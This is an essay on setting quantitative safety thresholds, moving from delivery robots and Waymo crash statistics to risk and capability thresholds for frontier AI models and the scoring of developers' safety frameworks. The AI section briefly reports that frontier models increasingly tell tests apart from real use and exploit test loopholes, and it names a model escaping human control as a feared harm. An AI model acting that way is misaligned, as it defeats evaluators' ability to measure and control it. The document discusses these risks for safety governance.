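The word "overall" gives designers some freedom. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), which covers automated road transport, lets designers offset a weakness in one part of a system with a strength in another or with an operating rule. For example, a robot with poorer cameras might compensate by driving more slowly. For urban rail, however, STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) does not let an operator offset a higher risk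 of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as trains hitting pedestrians. STRMTG's reasons are the severity of collective accidents and the public's aversion to them.

Both guides also exclude safety gains from modal shift, which means people moving from a more dangerous form of transport to the new one. Suppose some shoppers stop driving to the supermarket because the robots deliver, and this prevents 0.15 deaths a year. The single-brake fleet would then reduce total deaths by 0.05 a year but still fail the French test. STRMTG's rail guide argues that counting such gains would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. Almost any train looks safe compared with a car, so an operator could use the comparison to excuse poor engineering. The exclusion protects against that, but it sometimes blocks a service that would save lives overall.

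The choice of baseline largely determines how strict the rule is. STRMTG normally requires a reference system of the same type that has run for at least two years with a good safety record. The operator must also account for improvements in engineering practice since the reference system was designed, so copying an old system isn't always enough. Few driverless delivery services have a suitable predecessor, and an operator without one can carry out a detailed risk analysis instead.

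STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to derive collision targets for that analysis from French crash records. The human reference must be a competent and careful driver, held to a still higher standard because professional drivers provide the service being compared. The guide also calls for safety margins because the technology is new and the public expects a lot of it. These adjustments could reverse the result for the robots. If careful professional couriers would cause only 0.15 deaths a year, the fleet would fail even with two brakes.

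A comparison with the past also does little to show which safety improvements are worth making now. Robots that caused 0.29 deaths a year would still compare favorably with the original couriers even if a cheap software change could halve that figure. An ALARP test would be better at identifying such a change where no engineering standard already requires it.

### A positive balance of risks

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, proposed a similar comparison for automated vehicles. Under its second rule, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under its third rule, technologically unavoidable residual risks need not prevent the systems' introduction if the balance is positive. The Commission added that introducing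 them might even be morally required if it prevented enough harm.

The two-brake fleet meets this condition by saving 0.1 lives a year, or one every ten years. The criterion treats a death from a robot and a death from a courier's van as equally bad, which is hard to dispute if the aim is to save lives. It also shows when a ban would lead to more deaths than it prevents, as a ban on the two-brake fleet would.

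It is less clear how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, contrast two earlier studies. Kalra and Groves popularised the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Liu and colleagues found that the public might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance might require vehicles a hundred times as safe. The two-brake fleet, which is 1.5 times as safe as the couriers, would meet the 10% standard but fall far short of the other two.

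The balance can also credit the automation with safety gains that come from other equipment. Koopman and Widen describe a new vehicle with automatic emergency braking whose self-driving software makes it more dangerous. The vehicle may still be safer than the average car, because many older cars lack automatic emergency braking. They call this a "risk subsidy". As evidence, they cite Goodall's analysis of an automation feature that needs constant human supervision. Early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, although their cars still did much better than the average American vehicle. A fairer test of the delivery robots would compare them with couriers driving vans that have equally good brakes.

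A company might also accept more deaths now in the hope that experience will make its robots much safer. If single-brake robots ran for five years, they would cause 0.5 more deaths than the couriers. If the company then reduced deaths to 0.1 a year, it would offset those extra deaths in another two and a half years. But the extra deaths would occur before anyone knew whether the robots would improve, and the people at risk during the first five years might have moved away or died by the time they did.

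### Risk moved onto vulnerable people

All the calculations so far spread the danger evenly over the city. Suppose instead that 90% of the deaths fall on 2,000 blind or disabled residents, because the robots often fail to recognise white canes and wheelchairs. With one brake, each of these residents faces a yearly risk of:

0.4 × 0.9 ÷ 2,000 = 1.8 in 10,000

That is above the upper limit for members of the public. The other 198,000 residents face about 0.2 in a million each, and the citywide average is still 2 in a million. A council that looked only at the average would approve a service that put some residents at unacceptable risk.

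The second brake doesn't remove the problem. If it halves the risk for everyone, the disabled residents' risk falls to 0.9 in 10,000, just below the limit, and the fleet causes a third fewer deaths than the couriers did. But if the couriers' victims were spread evenly across the city, each disabled resident used to face a risk of only 1.5 in a million, so replacing the couriers with the fleet has raised their risk sixtyfold.

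Koopman and Widen argue that a net reduction in risk is necessary but not sufficient. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve total deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They cite a 2020 report on the ethics of automated vehicles for the European Commission, which recommended that no category of road user should face an increased risk of harm, even if the total falls. The German commission had already asked for vehicles that pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. It also said that in unavoidable accidents, those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

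Defenders of the net balance can reply that the people whom the robots save matter just as much, even though nobody can name them. If the council banned the two-brake fleet to protect disabled residents, there would be 0.1 more deaths a year. An absolute rule against increasing any group's risk would also be very hard to satisfy. Koopman and Widen's examples of groups include road workers, children, older people, cyclists and people with darker skin. With enough groups, at least one is likely to fare worse under almost any change, and a single death can sharply raise a small group's death rate.

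This reply is a good objection to giving every conceivable group a veto, but it doesn't justify ignoring how the risk is distributed. The council has options besides accepting the fleet as designed or banning it. The company could improve the robots' detection of canes and wheelchairs, slow them down near people or keep them off narrow pavements. If such changes cost a reasonable amount, it is false that disabled residents must bear the danger so that others can live.

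Existing ALARP guidance only partly deals with the problem. If a safety measure moves risk from the same hazard onto other people, HSE lets a company subtract that risk from the measure's benefit. Its example is a fan that protects workers by blowing fumes out towards the public. This again nets risks and benefits across different people. HSE recognises that the public may be especially concerned about vulnerable victims, but it expects companies to consider that concern only where regulations or official guidance call for it.

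A better approach is to combine the criteria. Before launch, the council would name the groups most likely to be at risk and apply the upper limit to a typical member of each. It would also require fewer deaths overall than the couriers caused. It would then use ALARP to decide how much further the company must reduce the risk. In the two-brake fleet, disabled residents still account for 0.18 deaths a year. Their risk is close to the upper limit, which supports a disproportion factor of about 10. At $2 million per death averted, the company would have to spend up to $3.6 million a year (0.18 × $2 million × 10) on a measure that removed their remaining risk.

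## Turning the criterion into a number and testing a system against it

If a council requires delivery robots to cause fewer deaths than the couriers they replace, it has to decide which deaths count, over what distance or period, and which couriers to compare them with before it can test a fleet. Robotaxis are the best example of these steps, because they have driven far enough to produce evidence and governments have collected crash statistics on ordinary cars for decades.

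### From a criterion to an allowance

Suppose a robotaxi company promises to be twice as safe as human drivers. It first has to choose which harm the promise covers. Most people have deaths in mind, but deaths are so rare that a small fleet may go years without one even if it is unsafe. Injuries and airbag deployments happen often enough to count within months, but they are an imperfect guide to deaths, since a car that avoids most minor crashes could still be dangerous at high speed. The company decides to limit deaths and to count anyone killed in a crash involving one of its cars, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

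Exposure for cars is usually measured in miles, but it is easy to compare the wrong per-mile rates. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so 10.5 million vehicles crashed, or 3.3 per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles' crashes, so it should be compared with the rate for vehicles. As Waymo explains on its safety data page, someone who used the rate for crashes would conclude that a fleet with exactly the human crash rate was much worse than human drivers. The national death rate has a milder version of this problem because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so it is a slightly strict baseline for a fleet.

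For that baseline, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the American rate in 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 the year before. The rate is still changing. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a separate estimate of 1.12 for the half-year. The rate also varies a lot by country. Koopman and Widen cite a British rate of one death per 192 million miles, about half the American one, so a system meant to match human drivers would have to be roughly twice as safe in Britain.

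Being twice as safe as the 2025 American rate means at most 0.55 deaths per 100 million miles, or 5.5 per billion. The company then divides this total among the ways its cars could kill someone. Aircraft certification gives every catastrophic failure condition the same share, but a robotaxi company might allow more for the hazards that are hardest to reduce:

| Hazard | Allowance (deaths per billion miles) |
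|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 1.5 |
| Colliding with another vehicle at a junction | 1.0 |
| Other drivers hitting the robotaxi | 1.0 |
| Leaving the road or hitting a fixed object | 0.5 |
| Brake, steering or computer failure | 0.5 |
| Reserve for hazards nobody has identified | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **5.5** |

Each engineering team now has its own target. A regulator should ask to see the split as well as the total, because the company could raise the pedestrian allowance, lower the others and still meet the limit.

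### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true death rate is r per mile, the probability of such a record is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). That probability falls to 5% when:

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true death rate were above 3/n per mile, a fleet would have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. To show that its cars are no deadlier than the average American driver, a company needs about 273 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.10 × 100 million). It needs about 545 million to show that they are twice as safe, and about 576 million to show that they match the British rate.

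These figures depend on the choice of 95% confidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, demonstrating parity with human drivers would take only 63 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

A single death makes the test harder without settling it. With the exact Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, the requirements become:

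| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show parity | Miles needed to show half the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million | 545 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 863 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 1.14 billion |
| 3 | 705 million | 1.41 billion |

For the delivery robots, the unit is one year of running the whole fleet. Showing that they cause fewer than the couriers' 0.3 deaths a year takes 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 years without a death. Even a fleet safer than the couriers would probably fail this test. With two brakes, the robots cause 0.2 deaths a year, which gives them only a 14% chance of going ten years without one. After a death, the council could not tell whether the robots were more dangerous than the couriers or had been unlucky.

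### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning. With the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that showing parity with human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars did not have a perfect record, estimating a human-like death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Detecting a real 20% improvement, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same cars. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

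On a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones objected to the assumption of a hundred-car fleet. He called the 400-year figure for the 8.8 billion miles silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover that distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied on the same list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before mass operation begins. A regulator can't require evidence from 100,000 cars before allowing the first thousand.

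The 11-billion-mile figure also assumes a small improvement. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87% chance of demonstrating parity within 572 million miles, because it would probably cause no more than two deaths in that distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes the related criticism that RAND, Volvo and the driving-system maker Mobileye used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The paper proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The inaccuracy matters for very safe cars but doesn't undermine the 11 billion figure, which implies almost a hundred deaths.

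Waymo's fleet has shortened the time needed to drive these distances. It had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo's own figures for San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin total 262.7 million by the end of June 2026. The increase over those six months is equivalent to about 184 million miles a year. At that pace, the fleet would drive the distance needed to show parity in a year and a half and the 11 billion miles in 60 years.

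### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They compared crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of robotaxi companies with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 79% fewer crashes with injuries, according to *Claims Journal*'s *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The researchers divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

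The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving using liability claims, which other people make against a driver's insurance. Unlike crash counts, these claims partly filter out crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with human drivers of recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so very little of Waymo's advantage seems to come from having newer vehicles.

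By the end of June 2026, Waymo's total across five metropolitan areas was 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The last row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The exact upper bound for three events is 7.75, or 0.029 per million miles, which is still about 86% below the human rate, so chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap. A few missing cases could change the percentage, though. Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in this category, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time.

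There is much less evidence on deaths alone. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it publishes no separate count of deaths. Its total mileage in June almost matched the 273 million death-free miles needed to show parity with the national rate, but nobody can apply the rule of three without knowing how many people died. The comparison should also use the death rate on the city streets where Waymo drives, which may differ considerably from the national rate.

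The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In August 2026 another vehicle struck a pedestrian in Dallas and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo, as Simon Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison. A company that counts crashes regardless of fault, as Waymo does, should count such a death. The human baseline includes people who died through no fault of the driver, so excluding these deaths from only the company's count would bias the comparison.

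### An independent check

Because Waymo has a stake in these results, the most useful test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Eric Teoh, David Kidd and Luke Riexinger read the crash reports that several companies had filed for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

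IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied a lot by city. Its crash rate was 35% below theirs in San Francisco, 71% below in Los Angeles and 76% below in Phoenix, but 4% above in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, as Collision Repair Mag noted, and human drivers would average two crashes over that distance. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in that area over a longer period, so its advantage there seems to be much larger for injury crashes than for crashes in general.

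### What could distort the comparison

Choosing a human baseline partly means choosing what to promise. Waymo compares itself with all drivers, including drunk ones, because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo. British law sets the standard at a careful and competent driver. No crash database gives that driver's death rate, because police record whether drivers in crashes were drunk but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that put alcohol in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers covered a negligible share of the miles, removing those crashes would lower the 2025 rate to about 0.65 deaths per 100 million miles and raise the distance needed to show parity to 462 million miles. This rough estimate probably sets too strict a standard for a robotaxi, because drunk drivers can hit robotaxis too.

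Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver to judge how its software avoids collisions, but not as a baseline for crash rates. Professional drivers would be another sensible baseline for a taxi service. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human Uber and other ride-hail drivers, although for Waymo they had only about a million driverless miles, as reported to California's regulator. Waymo says public data on ride-hail drivers still don't cover a wide enough range of crash outcomes.

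Differences in crash reporting affect the result in both directions. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes its results look worse. The IIHS method also seems to count against Waymo, because it includes crashes that a reasonable person would report, while many drivers don't report them in order to protect their insurance premiums.

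Companies write the crash reports themselves, which creates a bias in the other direction. Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) used a language model to sort the crash descriptions that companies file with NHTSA. In 512 of the crashes, the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, but the model classed 240 of these as unlikely to be reported to the police, almost always because the written description didn't mention the police. The model also tended to follow the company's framing. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven. Human readers may be less influenced by the framing, but the IIHS researchers had to work from the same descriptions.

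Jang also found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, with nobody inside to hurt. This accounted for about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in how often a fairly serious crash injured someone. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes triggering an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result. But the injury rate in occupied cars would be more informative than the average for a passenger deciding whether to get in.

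The types of road also have to match. Koopman and Widen point out that the deadliest class of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest in Pennsylvania. Waymo and IIHS both exclude freeways from their comparisons, and Waymo also adjusts the human rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Its results don't apply to snow, which the cities in the comparison rarely get, and they provide little evidence about freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

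Software changes are a deeper problem, because the rule of three assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, explaining correctly that smaller groups would have too few miles for a statistical result. Even if a new version had driven 30 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 10 per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate. But older versions' miles are relevant only if the new one is at least as safe, which is what the company needs to show. The cars in a fleet also share their faults. Koopman and Widen describe how a bad update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once, so a long safe record may give little warning of a cluster of crashes.

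Finally, the companies supply much of the data. Waymo volunteers its mileage and publishes the files behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Other companies don't release their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate rates from the 50 police-reportable crashes it counted for Cruise or the 10 for Zoox. The good results apply only to Waymo, which had an incentive to publish them. All these problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't look large enough to overturn the finding that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of street.

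### Building a safety case

Road statistics are available only after people have faced the risk, and they can't be used to test the separate allowances. Showing by driving alone that mechanical and computer failures cause fewer than 0.5 deaths per billion miles would take 6 billion miles without a death. A safety case therefore breaks the main claim, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, into smaller claims that engineers can check in other ways. The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving requires a safety case.

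In the invented robotaxi company's safety case, one claim is that its cars will stay within the pedestrian allowance of 1.5 deaths per billion miles. Suppose that the whole allowance covers a single situation, in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The company could combine several kinds of evidence:

- Road driving shows that this happens once every 10,000 miles.
- Crash research shows that one in ten of the resulting collisions would be fatal at the speeds the cars drive.
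- Simulation estimates how often the car fails to stop in time.
- Track tests with dummies check that the real brakes and sensors perform as the simulator assumes.
- Engineering analysis covers faults too rare to appear in any of these tests, such as a brake failing at the wrong moment.

The first two figures convert the allowance into a limit on collisions:

1.5 deaths per billion miles × 10,000 miles per encounter ÷ 0.1 deaths per collision = 1.5 collisions per 10,000 encounters

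By the rule of three, 20,000 simulated encounters without a collision would show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit. A computer can run those quickly, whereas testing the allowance on the road would take 2 billion miles of driving without such a death.

Waymo's real process is broadly similar. The main claim in its safety case is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company divides up the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each proposed software release against them. It treats the crash statistics as a later check on that process and says they are not meant to determine what is safe enough. Waymo has published the criteria in a separate paper, so outsiders can at least see what it checks.

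A safety case also affects how much confidence a clean record should give. Strigini argues that safe operation adds to the confidence already gained from engineering evidence, so strong claims depend heavily on that earlier confidence. Suppose the delivery robots are either good, causing 0.1 deaths a year, or bad, causing one a year. If the safety case justified 90% confidence that they were good, three years without a death would raise this to more than 99%. Starting from 50%, it would rise to only 94%. The council might reasonably accept three years of evidence instead of ten, but only if the safety case did justify 90% confidence.

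### How a safety case can mislead

The pedestrian calculation is only as accurate as its inputs. If pedestrians in a new city stepped out twice as often, and the collisions were twice as likely to be fatal, a car that had just met the limit would cause four times the permitted deaths, even though all 20,000 simulations had gone well. Running a million more would not help, because they would repeat the same assumptions. For example, if the simulator gives the car the pedestrian's exact position, the test can't show that the car's cameras sometimes miss people in the dark.

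The choice of situations to simulate can also make a system look safer than it is. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many mistakes that people make, but it doesn't show how often the software would make mistakes that people don't, because human drivers' crashes don't include those mistakes.

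The hazard list itself can be incomplete. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update software that had caused them to drive past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The Robot Report wrote that the Austin school district had listed 19 such incidents since the start of the school year. Waymo's crash comparison shows no crashes with serious injuries in Austin through June 2026. A car that passes a school bus illegally will usually not hit a child, so a safety case that measured only collisions would have missed the problem until a collision happened.

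The company that writes the safety case may also stop looking for evidence once it has enough to support the claim. A regulator can counter this by asking the company to state beforehand which results would make the claim fail, and by letting reviewers the company doesn't pay choose some of the tests. For the delivery robots, the council's reviewers might start by testing how the robots respond to people using white canes or wheelchairs, and repeat those tests on every new version of the software.

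## Setting thresholds for rare catastrophes from general-purpose AI

Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because both crash often enough for the rates to be measured. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no comparable data on the harms that worry them most. These include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack, and a model escaping its developer's control.

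An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that groups around the world attempt 0.3 attacks of a particular kind a year, or roughly one every three years. Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. A new model would raise the success rate to 6%. The expected deaths per year are:

Without the model: 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 6

With the model: 0.3 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 18

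The model adds 12 expected deaths a year, thirty times as many as the delivery robots cause with one brake. Successful attacks would still be rare, occurring about once every 56 years with the model and about once every 167 without it. By the rule of three, it would take 167 years without a successful attack to show that the rate was no higher than one in 56 years, but the developer will probably replace the model within a year or two.

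Attackers hide their failures, so these are harder to learn from than a robotaxi's minor collisions. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found the historical data weak even for cyberattacks, which are common. Software vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI, it will also become harder to find out how well they would have done without it.

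Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of accidents they have never seen by listing the ways components can fail and combining the probabilities. This works when they can identify most of the failures in advance. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to list them all, and the outcome depends on what attackers and defenders do with it.

### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers therefore rely mostly on capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards or a halt. They can test a model's abilities before release by giving it technical problems or having it attack a simulated computer network. They can also run an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it.

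*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds developers had published for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if, for example, it can automate an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets. Microsoft's equivalent is "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill. A model crosses one of the thresholds set by Magic, a smaller AI company, if it makes discovering new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. Meta starts from an outcome, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and works back to the abilities a model would need.

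Magic's threshold is the easiest to check because it contains a number, although someone still has to estimate what such an attack costs today. Microsoft's wording lets the company decide what "meaningful" means after seeing the test results.

Even a precise capability threshold doesn't measure risk. In the invented example, a perfect test would detect the rise in the success rate from 2% to 6%, but it wouldn't measure how many people attempt attacks or how many die when one succeeds. A model can also change how many people try. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort them. If the model in the example also doubled attempts to 0.6 a year, expected deaths would rise to 36 a year, and the model would add 30 instead of 12.

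Tests can also understate what a model can do. Frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit risk directly, for example by allowing a model to add no more than one expected death a year. They regard risk thresholds as more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

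The case for risk thresholds is that people care about a model's abilities only because they might lead to harm. A single measure of harm also lets a developer compare hazards. If a million dollars spent on biological safeguards would prevent ten times as many deaths as the same money spent on cyber safeguards, the developer should spend it on the biological ones. Two separate capability thresholds wouldn't show this. A risk threshold also leaves the developer free to choose its safeguards. If the developer sets the threshold early, its staff will find it harder to convince themselves that a finished and expensive model is safe enough.

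The main argument against numerical risk thresholds is that the estimates are so uncertain that a developer could choose favourable inputs and pass almost any model, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. A precise figure can also make a guess look like a measurement. Another objection is that a company has little right to decide how many deaths the public should accept. That is true, but it applies to capability thresholds too, because a company that decides which abilities are too dangerous is also deciding how much risk to accept, without stating the level.

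Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a developer defines risk thresholds, uses them to help set its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They think regulators, who have the most legitimacy, should eventually set the risk thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, the risk thresholds could inform decisions more directly.

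In the invented example, a limit of one added death a year would work like this. The model adds 12, so it is far over the limit. Without safeguards, it could raise the attackers' success rate by only a third of a percentage point:

1 ÷ (0.3 × 1,000) = 0.0033

No practical test could detect such a small change. Even if someone could safely stage the attack, an uplift study would need about 30,000 people in each group to distinguish 2% from 2.33% by the usual statistical standards. The developer would have to test something easier to measure, such as whether the model can help a novice complete the hardest step.

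The developer could also add safeguards. If these stopped 11 out of 12 attackers from getting the model's help, the added deaths would fall from 12 to one. The developer could then adopt a rule of releasing a model this capable only if its safeguards stop at least 92% of attackers.

### How one wrong input changes the result

The 92% figure depends on every input. The table shows how it changes when one input varies at a time and the limit stays at one added death a year.

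| Input changed | Added deaths a year | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 92% |
| 0.9 attempts a year instead of 0.3 | 36 | 97% |
| 4% succeed without AI instead of 2% | 6 | 83% |
| 10% succeed with the model instead of 6% | 24 | 96% |
| 100 deaths per success instead of 1,000 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 10,000 deaths per success instead of 1,000 | 120 | 99.2% |

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so errors in the same direction compound. If the attempts, the increase in the success rate and the deaths per success were all three times as high as assumed, the model would add 324 deaths a year. If all three were a third of the assumed values, it would add 0.44, and the developer could release it without safeguards.

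The compromise doesn't remove this uncertainty, because a capability threshold based on the wrong number of attempts will also be wrong. But the developer makes the estimate before it has a finished model ready to release, and if it publishes the estimate, outsiders can challenge each input separately.

Researchers have started to make such estimates systematically. Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first estimate each input without AI, using historical rates, case studies and expert reviews. They then ask experts how a model with a given test score would change each input, and run simulations to turn the answers into a range of expected harm. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to crimes such as phishing and ransomware attacks on small businesses. These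 crimes are good cases to start with because they happen often enough to leave records. The method will be much less reliable for an attack that nobody has carried out.

Most current risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper describes as rarely justified. In the example, a widely reported success would probably encourage more attempts. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked.

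### What developers' safety frameworks commit them to

Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks, after promising to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion. The total score gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

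Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores were lower for risk tolerance (the maximum risk a company will accept), which makes up about 9% of the total. Meta scored highest in that category with 22%, and the lowest scores were 3%.

Most of the tolerance score comes from three equally weighted criteria:

- **A tolerance at least in words for every risk.** Meta scored highest, at 75%, for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent.
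- **A probability attached to a described scenario.** No company scored above 10%.
- **Both severity and probability as numbers.** All twelve companies scored zero.

Some of the frameworks contain numbers, but only for severity. xAI's refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept.

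The rest of the tolerance score depends on how a company chose its limit. Only Google DeepMind received any credit for seeking outside guidance, and it got 10% for mentioning research and industry forums.

The overall ranking deserves some caution because Stelling and colleagues chose the weights according to their own view of what matters, and they graded published commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than a company's practice. A framework could also score well even if its threshold were far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that came third. Some developers have since revised their frameworks, including Anthropic in February 2026. The zeros for numerical risk tolerance are more convincing than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

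Unreliable risk estimates partly excuse the zeros. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But they also propose that developers derive those thresholds from a stated level of acceptable risk, and the companies have adopted capability thresholds without stating that level. A company can also ask the public or a regulator how much risk it should accept without waiting for better science.

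No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Without such a target, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's safeguards are closer to stopping 92% of attackers or 17%.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

The 12 added deaths in the example are the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, because a developer isn't responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. They recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise would mean far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

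Limiting the risk that AI adds to a baseline doesn't work as well when AI creates the danger. Murray and colleagues note that there is no baseline for a model escaping human control, so a developer would have to limit the total risk.

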